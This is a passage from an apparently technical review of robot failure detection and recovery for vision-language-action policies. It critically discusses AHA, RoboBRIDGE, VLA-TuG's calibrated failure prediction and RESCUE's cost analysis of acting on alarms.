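| A different simulator | 100% | 97% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
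| Failures of a real robot | 64% | 57% | 0.47 | 0.42 |

AHA's verdicts were better on all three sets, but its explanations were clearly better only on the real robot, where both models scored worst. Several other models got almost no verdicts right, which suggests the sets contain few successes. If so, a model that always answered "no" would do well, and the verdict scores are weak evidence about false alarms. AHA's lead was much larger on word overlap, but that measure favours a model that has learned the template's phrasing. None of the scores counts how often AHA named the right cause.

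Duan and colleagues replaced GPT-4 models with AHA in three existing systems, and task success rose by about 21 percentage points on average. The two large gains came from revising a reward function during training and from correcting plans in a simulator before the robot executed them. In the third system, AHA checked each subtask during execution to decide whether to repeat it or move on, and success rose by only 5%. That decision depended on whether the subtask had succeeded, so AHA's explanation of a failure mattered less.

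AHA's developers acknowledge that its explanations also stay close to the seven faults it was trained on. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) argues that a fixed list of faults essentially reduces explanation to classification, and trains a model to give open-ended explanations instead. *ProTracer* (2026) adds the robot's motion signals to the video to help find when a rollout first goes wrong, and it needs no additional training.

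More recent results cast doubt on AHA's approach of training a specialist model. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors built on vision-language models with 2,197 manipulation attempts from 14 public sources. The detectors only had to tell success from failure, which is easier than naming the cause. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the same models before fine-tuning, and worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to call the attempt a success, and more reasoning did not correct this. If diagnosis starts only after such a model detects a failure, many failures will never be diagnosed.

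### Choosing a response

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOBRIDGE*, use diagnosis to decide what the robot does next. Their system, RoboBRIDGE, surrounds a policy with software for perception, planning and monitoring. A planner divides the task into basic movements such as moving and gripping. While the robot carries these out, a small model checks about five times a second whether things are going as planned, and returns a yes or no with a confidence value. If the answer is no and the confidence exceeds a threshold, the robot stops, and a larger and slower model works out the cause. It then chooses one of four responses, listed here from the least recomputation to the most:

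1. Retry: repeat the current movement.
2. Regenerate: compute a new trajectory, but keep the plan and the recorded object positions.
3. Replan: make a new plan from the latest positions, which a perception program updates in the background.
4. Re-perceive: locate all the objects again, then make a new plan.

The diagnosis model can select any response on the list without the robot trying the earlier ones first. It should select the one that takes the least effort and will still solve the problem. If the gripper slipped off the cup, a retry may be enough. If the cup's recorded position is unreliable, only the fourth response is sure to replace that position.

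Yoon and colleagues tested the monitor on 16 simulated kitchen tasks, such as closing a drawer or turning off a tap, with a policy called GR00T-N1.5. The policy alone succeeded in 6.2% of rollouts. With RoboBRIDGE but no monitor, the rate was 6.6%, and with the monitor it was 14.7%. These percentages match 17, 18 and 40 successes in 272 rollouts each. Claude Opus 4.6 did both the planning and the diagnosis. With other language models the monitor helped less, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it did not help at all. The team concludes that diagnosis requires a capable model, which may be true, but some of these comparisons involve very few successes. The percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (8.0% without the monitor and 9.8% with it) match 9 and 11 successes in 112 rollouts each.

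The monitor as a whole improved task success, but the experiment doesn't show that diagnosis did, because Yoon and colleagues switched the quick check and the diagnosis on and off together. Stopping after a failure and trying again might account for much of the gain. A fairer test would keep the check and compare the chosen responses with a rule that always retries. They also did not measure how often the diagnosis was right. On eight further pick-and-place tasks, GR00T-N1.5 never succeeded, with or without RoboBRIDGE, so no choice of response could make up for what the policy was unable to do.

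### When the diagnosis is wrong

Suppose somebody bumps the table, and the diagnosis model misclassifies the missed grasp as a slip and selects a retry. If the controller moves to the planner's coordinates, the gripper returns to the same empty spot. Regenerating the trajectory would not help either, because it keeps the recorded positions. A VLA policy might correct the mistake by itself, because it uses new images. RoboBRIDGE also has a safeguard that does not depend on diagnosis, but it runs only after each movement is complete. It compares the latest object positions with those in the plan and recomputes the remaining movements if the difference is too large.

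Overestimating the problem usually does less harm than underestimating it. If the gripper merely slipped and the robot locates every object again, it loses some time. Underestimating the problem leads to more grasp attempts, and each failure may push the cup closer to the vase. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the more thorough response is therefore often safer, if the robot can wait safely. A later section describes a road collision in which a misdiagnosis made the outcome much worse.

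Choosing the right cause also means going back far enough in time. If a robot parks too far from the counter to reach a cup, retrying the grasp won't help. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 81 failed rollouts of a simulated mobile robot and traced each to the earliest error that the robot never corrected. If the robot failed to grasp an object and later failed to place it, for example, the cause was the grasp. They attributed 21% of the failures to planning, 26% to navigation and base positioning, and 53% to manipulation.

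They then added a remedy for each group, including a check before each manipulation that the target is within reach, without changing the underlying policy. Success rose from 19% to 47%, and on a real robot from 5 to 13 of 20 attempts. This is better evidence that diagnosis can improve task success, but the diagnosis was done offline, with resources that a robot doesn't have in the middle of a task. Three runs of an AI coding agent proposed the causes, and people checked them against complete recordings. Both the agent and the people could consult the simulator's exact object positions.

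RoboBRIDGE's four responses cannot fix every failure. Yoon and colleagues describe cases in which a failed contact left an object in a position that prevented the robot from completing the task, and further retries only wasted steps. They suggest adding calibrated criteria for when to give up, since RoboBRIDGE's monitoring thresholds and recovery rules are still set by hand.

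## Predicting the kind of failure and limiting both errors (VLA-TuG)

RoboBRIDGE diagnoses a failure only after it has happened, when the policy may no longer be able to finish the task. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six policies could continue from 2,178 simulated situations left by failed rollouts. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, completes 97.6% of one group of tasks from the normal starting positions, but only 15.6% from these situations. When the failure had disturbed another object that now blocked the task, the best result on any group of tasks was 12.4%. An alarm before the mistake should therefore leave the robot with a much easier problem.

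In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) present VLA-TuG, a small network designed to raise such an alarm and identify the likely failure mode at the same time. They also calibrate its threshold against separate limits on false alarms and on failures that it misses or detects too late.

### Inputs and outputs

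Like SAFE, VLA-TuG reads numbers the policy has already computed. It takes them from one layer of the policy's vision-language network (layer 18 in π0.5, layer 16 in NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7). At each step, it separately averages the vectors for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers.

As in SAFE-LSTM, a recurrent layer reads these vectors in order. One output uses the layer's state to compute a failure score between 0 and 1, and another uses it to spread probability over ten failure modes. These include acting on the wrong object, choosing the wrong destination, failing to grasp, knocking something over and making no progress. In the cup example, the score might reach 0.7 while the mode output gives 60% to a failed grasp and 25% to a knocked-over object. With GR00T, all this adds 0.12 milliseconds to a 54-millisecond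 policy call.

### Training on the steps before the failure

SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure. VLA-TuG labels only the steps up to the failure onset this way and leaves later steps out of training. Podolinsky and colleagues reason that the later steps show what a failed task looks like, such as an empty gripper or a cup on the floor, so a network trained on them would learn to recognise failures that have already happened.

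They tested this on 3,180 simulated rollouts of 228 tasks, plus 399 rollouts of eight tasks on a real Kinova arm. Ten of the simulated tasks come from LIBERO-10, on which both policies rarely failed, so the team obscured the main camera's view in half of the rollouts. The other 218 come from LIBERO-X, a harder benchmark on which GR00T failed in about 58% of rollouts. The team held out LIBERO-X tasks in three ways: by individual task, by new combination of familiar elements, and by entire skill, such as pushing a button.

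The table compares early detection on unseen tasks. The score is the average early detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so a perfect monitor scores 100. A monitor that raised alarms at random on the first step would score 20, because its detection rate would equal its false-alarm rate, which averages 20% over that range.

| Unseen tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
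| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Real robot | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

VLA-TuG beats both versions of SAFE in four of the six rows, but only two of those leads exceed one point. The "up to 30%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain over SAFE-LSTM on new skills. On the real robot, every method scores close to the random score of 20, and SAFE-LSTM outscores VLA-TuG if the failure onsets are one second later than labeled.

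Training the same network with SAFE's labels isolates the labels' effect. The score fell from 39.0 to 21.6 on new skills and from 47.0 to 31.3 on new combinations. It barely changed on new tasks, and it rose slightly with π0.5 on LIBERO-10. Rollout length may explain why the benchmarks differ. On LIBERO-X, the failure comes after about 12 seconds on average, but a failed rollout can last 60 seconds, so most of SAFE's failure labels fall on steps after the mistake. LIBERO-10 rollouts last at most about 26 seconds, and the failure comes after 10 or 11 seconds.

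VLA-TuG's labels still mark the first step of a failed rollout as a failure, and the early detection rate gives full credit for an alarm on that step. Some of its early alarms may therefore occur because the policy is generally bad at the task, as SAFE's first-step alarms probably do. Labeling only the last 2.4 seconds before the onset would focus training on the immediate signs of trouble, but it lowered the score in every simulated setting.

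### Testing each threshold against two limits

SAFE's calibration limits only false alarms. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) had already trained failure predictors for a drone and a robot arm with guaranteed bounds on both false alarms and missed failures. VLA-TuG's second limit also takes timing into account.

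Its calibration method is Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed for prediction models in general. The engineer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α, a minimum early detection rate β and an acceptable chance of error δ, which is 10% for VLA-TuG. The method then goes through a list of candidate thresholds. For each one, it starts from the assumption that the threshold violates at least one of the two limits, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration rollouts make that assumption very unlikely. The guarantee is:

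P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β, for every accepted threshold) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose there are 80 successful and 100 failed calibration rollouts, which is typical of the LIBERO-X runs, and the monitor must have a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and an early detection rate of at least 35%. At some threshold, the monitor raises an alarm in six of the successes and detects 50 of the failures early. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the probability of six or fewer false alarms would be 0.18%. If the true early detection rate were 35%, the probability of 50 or more early detections would be 0.15%. The method compares the larger of these two probabilities with a cut-off, which is 0.25% for VLA-TuG, so this threshold passes. It would fail with one more false alarm or one fewer early detection.

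The cut-off is so far below 10% because VLA-TuG tests 181 candidate thresholds, and a bad one could pass by chance. Low thresholds tend to cause too many false alarms and high ones tend to miss too many failures, so any good ones probably lie in between. The method starts at 40 points along the list and moves up from each until a threshold fails. Each search gets an equal share of the 10%, or 0.25%. A search needs no further correction, because it can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test.

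Podolinsky and colleagues use the accepted threshold with the highest early detection rate on the calibration rollouts. They can choose it after seeing the results because the guarantee covers all accepted thresholds at once. If none passes, the method abstains and returns no threshold.

Conformal prediction, as SAFE uses it, always returns a threshold if there are enough calibration rollouts, but it limits the false-alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets. Learn-then-Test instead limits the chance that the engineer's own threshold exceeds the allowed rate for either type of error.

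That assurance takes more data and a wide safety margin. In the example, the monitor could interrupt at most 7.5% of the recorded successes for the engineer to certify a limit of 20%. On the real robot, each run had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration. Even with no false alarms in 14 successes, the test could not certify a limit below about 35%. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore ran this analysis only in simulation.

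### How often the limits held

VLA-TuG was calibrated in 14 LIBERO-X runs, which differed in the held-out tasks or in how the rollouts were divided. On new rollouts of familiar tasks, both limits held in every run for which Learn-then-Test returned a threshold. On unseen tasks, calibration and test rollouts are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee does not apply. The table shows how often the limits still held on unseen tasks. Its last column gives the results for a constant conformal threshold on the same network's score, with the same false-alarm target.

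| Limits (false alarms / early detection) | Runs with a threshold | False-alarm limit held | Early detection limit held | False-alarm limit held, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 14 |
| 20% / 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 14 |
| 25% / 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 14 |
| 30% / 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 14 |
| 40% / 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 14 |
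| 50% / 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 14 |

The results for Learn-then-Test and conformal prediction cover different runs, so Learn-then-Test's much better results don't make for a fair comparison. Depending on the limits, Learn-then-Test abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, probably those in which VLA-TuG separated failures from successes least well. The conformal results include those runs. It would be fairer to compare both methods only on the runs where Learn-then-Test returned a threshold.

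The number of abstentions also depends on how the team chose the limits. For each false-alarm limit, they report the highest early detection limit that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the 14 runs, so it abstains in at most seven runs for any reported pair of limits. At a false-alarm limit of 10%, it certified none of the runs, even with early detection limits as low as 10%.

The two methods also have different guarantees. On familiar tasks, the conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs, and Podolinsky and colleagues write that such methods can give "a false sense of safety". But conformal prediction limits only the average false-alarm rate, which was at or below every target except 25%, where it was 25.1%.

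Much of the difference comes from how cautious the threshold is. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, Learn-then-Test produced 15.5% false alarms and 37.0% early detection on unseen tasks. A conformal threshold with a target of 10% produced 15.6% and 35.3%. An engineer could therefore get much the same monitor from conformal prediction by setting the target to half the false-alarm rate she can tolerate. Learn-then-Test determines how much margin her data require and whether they can support her limits at all, which is useful to know before deployment. If they can't, it abstains, and the robot has no calibrated monitor until she collects more data, improves the detector or accepts weaker limits.

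### The chance that an alarm is true

Neither limit directly gives the number that matters when an alarm goes off, which is the probability that the rollout will fail. This also depends on how often rollouts fail in the first place. Let π be the share of rollouts that fail, d the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and f the false-alarm rate. True alarms then make up πd of all rollouts, and false alarms make up (1 − π)f. Bayes' rule divides the true alarms by all alarms:

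P(failure | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If 10% of rollouts fail, and the monitor detects 80% of failures with 5% false alarms, then 1,000 rollouts produce 80 true alarms and 45 false ones. An alarm is correct 80 times out of 125, or 64%. The same monitor looks much better or worse at other failure rates:

| Rollouts that fail | True alarms in 10,000 rollouts | False alarms in 10,000 rollouts | Chance that an alarm is true |
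|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 4,640 | 210 | 96% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by d/f, which is 16 for this monitor. If 10% of rollouts fail, the odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, so 64% of alarms are correct. If only 1% fail, the odds rise from 1:99 to 16:99, and most alarms are false. To get back to 64%, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.45%. Certifying a limit that low with VLA-TuG's procedure would take more than 1,300 successful calibration rollouts with no false alarms. So as a policy improves, its monitor needs to become much more accurate to keep its alarms equally credible.

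Podolinsky and colleagues put their two limits into the formula and get a lower bound of 58% to 71% on the chance that an alarm is true. A limit on false alarms alone can't provide such a bound. But about 58% of the LIBERO-X rollouts fail, so random alarms would be right about that often. The lowest bound comes from limits of at most 15% false alarms and at least 15% early detection, which random alarms could also meet.

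With error limits of 20% and 35%, VLA-TuG raised false alarms in 10.4% of successful rollouts on familiar tasks and caught 58.1% of failures in time. About 90% of its alarms were true, above the bound of 71%. If the policy failed only 10% of the time and the error rates stayed the same, about 38% of alarms would be true, or slightly more if late detections also count, and the bound would drop to 16%.

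### Naming the failure mode

Some failure modes are more common than others. On LIBERO-X, 37% of failures involve the wrong object, and on the real robot 57% are failed grasps. To keep a common mode from dominating the result, the team merged the rarest classes and averaged the accuracy over the remaining ones. The table gives VLA-TuG's accuracy at its first alarm.

| Test | Top prediction, seen tasks | Top prediction, unseen tasks | Top three, unseen tasks | Chance (top / top three) |
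|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 34.2% | 25.5% | 59.9% | 14.3% / 42.9% |
| New combinations | 35.6% | 22.6% | 56.3% | 14.3% / 42.9% |
| New skills | 33.6% | 20.3% | 56.3% | 14.3% / 42.9% |
| Real robot | 54.3% | 21.7% | 70.4% | 20.0% / 60.0% |

The predictions are better than chance throughout, but on unseen tasks the top prediction is right only about a fifth to a quarter of the time. The abstract reports a 44% relative improvement in top-three accuracy on unseen tasks. This compares VLA-TuG's 56.3% on new skills with the 39.0% from always naming the three most common modes in the training data. Picking three modes at random scores slightly higher than that baseline, at 42.9%.

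Warning early also makes diagnosis harder. On new skills, the same network predicted the failure mode with 20.3% accuracy at its first alarm and 30.0% at the labeled failure onset. At the first alarm, the gripper may still be moving normally towards the cup, and several different mistakes are still possible.

Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the riskiest of the three most likely modes. If one of the three is a collision with the vase, for instance, the robot would stop even though a failed grasp was more likely. This is cautious, but on unseen LIBERO-X tasks the correct mode is missing from the top three about 40% of the time.

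### Labels from a language model

Gemini 3.5 Flash labeled the onset and mode of each failure from rollout videos, at about one cent per failed rollout. It first processed the whole video to identify the mode and a rough onset, then refined the onset using a slowed-down clip around that moment. These labels determine which steps VLA-TuG trains on and which alarms count as early, so inaccurate onset times would make the early detection guarantee less meaningful.

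*ProTracer* tested another Gemini model, 3.1 Pro, on a similar task. In short clips (12 seconds on average), the model placed the onset within one second of the annotated moment for 55% of failures and named the right type of failure for 50%. In clips averaging 54 seconds, these figures fell to 21% and 39%, and the average timing error was about 10 seconds. Many failed LIBERO-X rollouts are probably closer in length to the longer clips. A second look at a short clip can refine a roughly correct onset, but it won't help if the first estimate is 10 seconds off.

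When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every failure onset one or two seconds later, VLA-TuG's rank on LIBERO-X did not change. This suggests that the rank is robust to small, uniform errors in onset times, but the test does not cover large errors that vary between rollouts.

Failed grasps may be particularly hard to label. Navasardyan and colleagues found that vision-language models do little better than chance when success depends on whether the robot made contact with an object, and none exceeded a balanced accuracy of 60% on assembly tasks of this kind. Park and colleagues' detector avoids this problem in training because it needs only one label per rollout, but measuring whether its alarms come early still requires labels for when failures begin.

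### From an alarm to a correction

VLA-TuG's predictions are meant to guide steering. When the score crosses the threshold, the software pauses the policy, applies a correction based on the predicted failure mode, and resumes the policy. In simulation, it moves the gripper towards the destination if it predicts a wrong target or a bad placement, and sideways if it predicts a failed grasp. For all other modes, it has the policy replan. In one example, the robot is about to put a bowl into the wrong compartment of a dish drainer. After the alarm and a nudge to the left, it puts the bowl in the correct place.

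The abstract says that this steering "improves task success", but the only evidence is a few selected examples in simulation and on the real robot. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the corrections as simple heuristics and acknowledge that they did not evaluate them. They give no success rates with and without steering. The examples also show only rollouts that were going to fail, whereas a real monitor would sometimes pause and nudge a robot that was about to succeed.

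## Testing whether an alarm is worth acting on (RESCUE)

A monitor that predicts failures well can still slow a robot's work. Its alarm may come when no available response would save the task, or it may interrupt a rollout that was about to succeed. A less accurate monitor can be more useful if it raises its alarm while an easy remedy still works. Comparing alarms with how rollouts ended does not show whether acting on an alarm helps, because it leaves out what would have happened if the robot had responded differently.

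*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to test whether an alarm is worth acting on, because software can restore the same moment many times and try different responses. In one rollout, a robot with a loose grip drops a block where it is hard to reach. If the robot continues, it keeps trying to pick up the block until time runs out. Resetting the scene gets the task done sooner, even counting the effort of the reset.

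### Trying two responses from the same moment

RESCUE runs the policy normally and saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy after every action chunk, which is every 8 steps for OpenVLA-OFT and every 10 for π0.5. It then restores the saved states and continues each rollout in one of two ways. Under continuation, the policy resumes immediately. Under scripted recovery, the arm first freezes, lowers and releases whatever it is holding, and retracts, and then the policy resumes. The script is the same whatever has gone wrong. It takes 20 or 30 steps, which leaves the policy less time because every rollout ends at step 220.

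The simulator adds small random errors to the arm's movements, so runs from the same state can end differently. RESCUE runs each response four times, or 16 times if the result is close to the required success rate. It uses a deliberately low estimate of the success rate to avoid declaring a state recoverable after a few lucky runs. To meet a requirement of 50%, a response must succeed in at least 3 of 4 runs, or 10 of 16. The study used 1,562 rollouts, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 restarts.

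The recoverability horizon is the latest saved moment from which some available response is still likely enough to work:

H = max{t : max_a Q(s_t, a) ≥ τ}

Here s_t is the saved state at step t, a is one of the available responses, and Q is the probability that this response completes the task in the remaining time. The required probability τ is 50% in the main analysis. In one failed rollout, the state at step 48 is the last to meet the requirement, so the horizon is step 48. If no state meets it, the rollout has no horizon.

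The table shows how many failed rollouts had at least one recoverable moment. LIBERO-Plus adds disturbances such as sensor noise to the LIBERO tasks. For the last two rows, the team weakened the policy by adding noise to its actions.

| Policy and setting | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
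| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate action noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong action noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable if the robot could use either response. In the 13 failures that had a horizon under both, the script typically moved it 40 steps later. With π0.5, the script rescued no more failures than continuing did, and the median horizon came earlier (step 70 instead of 90). In the two noisy settings, the script did worse than continuing. When random noise caused the problem, continuing may be enough, and the script only uses up time.

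Recoverability therefore depends on the robot's situation, the available responses and the deadline. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues gave π0.5 a fresh time allowance at each restart, the result changed for 29 of its 55 failures. *ForkCast* (2026) starts from the observation that no single repair suits every case. At the end of each action chunk, it makes a single decision about whether to intervene and which repair to use.

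For 52 of the 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures, continuing was not good enough from any saved moment, so the policy was probably unable to do those tasks from the start. Where continuing could work, the median horizon was step 44, a fifth of the way through the rollout. In rollouts where the robot dropped an object, the horizon came about 34 steps before the drop, so an alarm at the drop would have been too late.

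### Other ways to find the deadline

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar deadline for repairs in the middle of an action chunk. While the robot executes a chunk, CheckVLA uses a world model to predict what the cameras should show and compares the prediction with the new images. If the difference is too large, the policy rewrites the rest of the chunk. The deadline, called the irreversibility time, is the point after which none of the tested rewrites can save the task. An alarm counts as timely only if it comes after the deviation begins and the new actions can start before the deadline.

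CheckVLA raised timely alarms for 77.9% of the simulated disturbances that caused failures, with false alarms in about 5% of successful rollouts. But a timely alarm doesn't ensure that the policy can produce a repair. A single repair rescued only 16.9% of the rollouts that would otherwise have failed, and spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. A later section reports similar counts for planning with a world model.

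Computing the new actions also takes time, and this delay makes repairs less successful. With repeated repairs allowed, the success rate after a disturbance was 55.8% if the new actions were available immediately, 47.6% if they took 0.3 seconds and 31.4% if they took one second. Waiting for the next regular chunk gave 34.0%, so a repair that took a second was worse than no special response. Heavier disturbances were easier to detect but harder to repair, with 42% recoverable compared with 90% of light ones.

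"Irreversible" here means only that the tested repairs failed, and a better recovery routine might succeed. The same is true in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which also restores saved simulator states to test whether a robot can get back to a starting position for its task.

For some tasks, researchers can find the deadline on a real robot. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) studies an arm that carries an object on a flat tray at its highest joint speed. The researchers replay a movement that drops the object and trigger an emergency stop halfway to the drop. If the object stays on the tray, they try a later stop, and if it falls, an earlier one. Repeating this narrows down the last moment at which stopping still works.

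This search assumes that if a stop works at one moment, it also works at every earlier one. That may hold for most tray movements, but not for recovery in general. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 20 failures with more restarts, and in eight of them the script's chance of success did not simply decline over time. They therefore define the horizon as the latest recoverable moment, without assuming that every earlier moment is recoverable.

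PREFAIL's monitor predicts the risk of a drop from the object's motion relative to the tray. Shangguan and colleagues count an alarm after the deadline as a false positive, even if the object falls. On real movements, one version caught 98.5% of failures, and 94% of its alarms were correct and in time. Its correct alarms came, on average, 93% of the way to the deadline. The team treats 100% as ideal because the robot then gets the most work done before stopping, but an alarm that late leaves little room for delay. If the deadline is at 0.6 seconds, an alarm at 93% comes only 0.04 seconds before it.

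PREFAIL can also slow the arm as the risk rises, so a false alarm causes only a short delay. In one example, the arm would have dropped the object 0.86 seconds into a movement planned to take 1.2 seconds. With the speed adjustment, it finished in 1.3 seconds without dropping the object, whereas slowing down from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. The paper does not report overall success rates with and without the adjustment.

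### When stopping pays for itself

Even if an alarm comes before the deadline, acting on it may do more harm than good. RESCUE calculates whether acting is worthwhile for a robot that stops at every alarm, has its scene reset and starts again. The calculation doesn't require restarting the robot, because ordinary records of past rollouts contain all the numbers needed.

Costs are in units of one reset. A failed rollout needs a reset whether or not the robot stops early, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining running time. A false alarm adds a reset and another attempt, which may itself fail. The two balance at this false-alarm rate:

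f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never)

Δ = 1 + c × (t_fa − T_fa)

- p is the share of rollouts that fail.
- d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm.
- c is the cost of one step of running time.
- T_f is the average length of the failed rollouts with an alarm, and t_d is the average step at which the alarm comes.
- t_fa is the average step of a false alarm, and T_fa is how long the interrupted successes would have lasted on average.
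- Δ is the cost of a reset minus the running time saved by ending a successful attempt early.
- C_never is the average cost per completed task if the robot never stops early.

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 LIBERO-Plus rollouts, so the failure rate p is 13.7%, and p / (1 − p) is 66/415, or 0.159. A typical successful rollout takes 97 steps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues count its running time as a tenth of a reset, so each step counts as about 0.00103 resets.

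C_never follows from the same numbers. Each completed task requires one successful attempt and, on average, 0.159 failed ones. A failed attempt costs 1 for the reset and 0.227 for its 220 steps, so failures add 0.195 per completed task. The successful attempt costs about 0.102, which brings C_never to 0.297.

An ideal detector would stop all 66 failures at the first step and save 66 × 0.227, or about 15 resets. If false alarms come at the times observed for a real monitor, described below, Δ is 0.944 and each false alarm loses 0.944 + 0.297, or about 1.24 resets. Twelve false alarms would cancel the saving, so the limit is 12 false alarms in 415 successful rollouts, or 2.9%. The paper's limit ranges from 2.78% to 3.32%, depending on when the false alarms come and which rollouts they interrupt. For π0.5, which failed in 55 of 481 rollouts, the range is 2.02% to 2.39%. The limit is so low because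 successes far outnumber failures, and each false alarm loses more than five times what the best possible correct alarm saves.

A real monitor has much less room for error. One of the monitors raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for several chunks. It caught 87.9% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, at step 133 on average. False alarms came at step 61.9, in rollouts that would have finished at step 116. The break-even rate is therefore:

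f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.00103 × (220 − 133) / (0.944 + 0.297) ≈ 1.0%

The team had set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on new rollouts was 7.25%. Using the monitor added 0.0835 resets per completed task compared with never stopping (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139), a 28% increase. The monitor also did worse than never stopping at every other value of time the team tried, up to half a reset per successful rollout.

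### Good detection scores, poor decisions

The team compared this test with five measures of detection and timing. Three are versions of ROC-AUC, and one comes from *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026). It scales the length of each failed rollout to 1 and records when the alarm comes. A missed failure counts as 1, the same as an alarm at the very end. *VLA-FAIL* averages these times at each threshold, plots the average against the share of alarms that are correct, and uses the area under the curve as the score (lower is better).

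Seligmann and colleagues' measure doesn't require anyone to label the moment of failure, which they consider arbitrary if a policy can retry after a mistake. It can also distinguish between monitors that look equally accurate. On a real kitchen task, two detectors both ranked failures above successes perfectly, but one scored 0.20 on timing and the other 0.25.

Average detection time is closely related to RESCUE's formula. If all failed rollouts have the same length, 1 minus the average equals d × (T_f − t_d) / T_f, the share of failed running time that stopping would save. The gripper monitor's average is 0.65, so stopping at its alarms saves 35% of that time. The average captures the benefit of early alarms, but not how long a reset takes or whether it would help. A monitor that catches half the failures at 0.2 and misses the rest, which count as 1, has the same average, 0.6, as one that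 catches them all at 0.6. Both save the same amount of time, but if the robot drops things at 0.5, only the first monitor prevents any damage.

RESCUE includes 15 comparisons of real monitors, including detectors modelled on SAFE, with different policies and test sets. VLA-FAIL's measure favoured the monitor in all 15, and the five detection and timing measures together did so in 61 of 75 cases. In the cost test, no monitor was clearly better than never stopping. The contrast is somewhat unfair, since a detection measure presumably only has to show that a monitor beats chance, while the cost test requires it to beat a sensible alternative. When the alternative was random alarms at the same rate, monitors passed the cost test in 5 of 15 cases. The test can be passed, since a mock monitor with access to the outcome did so every time.

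The monitors failed for different reasons:

- The gripper monitor's alarms came too late to save much time.
- One SAFE-style detector ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate was 26.5% on new rollouts after calibration for 5%.
- A monitor that measures how much π0.5's sampled actions disagree had only 2.3% false alarms, within the ideal detector's range, but it still appeared to cost slightly more than it saved.

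Timing scores also need to be compared with chance. With continuation as the only response, every real monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the horizon, counting only cases with both an alarm and a horizon. For OpenVLA-OFT, however, alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, because the horizon is so early.

Rollout length can also inflate detection scores, which is why SAFE's LIBERO comparison cut all rollouts of a task to the same length. When RESCUE scored only an early part of each rollout, the gripper monitor's ROC-AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

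Choosing thresholds to minimise cost did not help much. In five of eight set-ups, the chosen threshold raised no alarms on new rollouts. Replacing the reset with scripted recovery cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no clear saving in the two main settings. Stopping reduced cost in some tests of the weakened policies. In the best case, where 34% of rollouts failed, a SAFE-style detector saved 0.043 resets per completed task.

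These results are a reason not to reset a fairly reliable robot at every alarm, but they are less informative about gentler responses. In CheckVLA, an unnecessary alarm only makes the policy rewrite part of a movement. On ordinary simulated rollouts without added disturbances, success rose from 61.4% to 68.9%, although repairs caused failures in 2.7% of the rollouts that would otherwise have succeeded. Liu and colleagues do not estimate how much the computation or these failures should count against the gain, but many more false alarms are acceptable when an intervention rarely does harm than when it always requires a reset.

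### Adding a cost for damage

All of RESCUE's experiments take place in simulation, and every failure is a timeout. Its cost model includes time and resets but not broken objects or injured people, so stopping may be much more worthwhile for a robot that works near fragile objects than it was in these experiments. The team chose the model's values rather than measuring them in a workplace, and tested only one recovery script.

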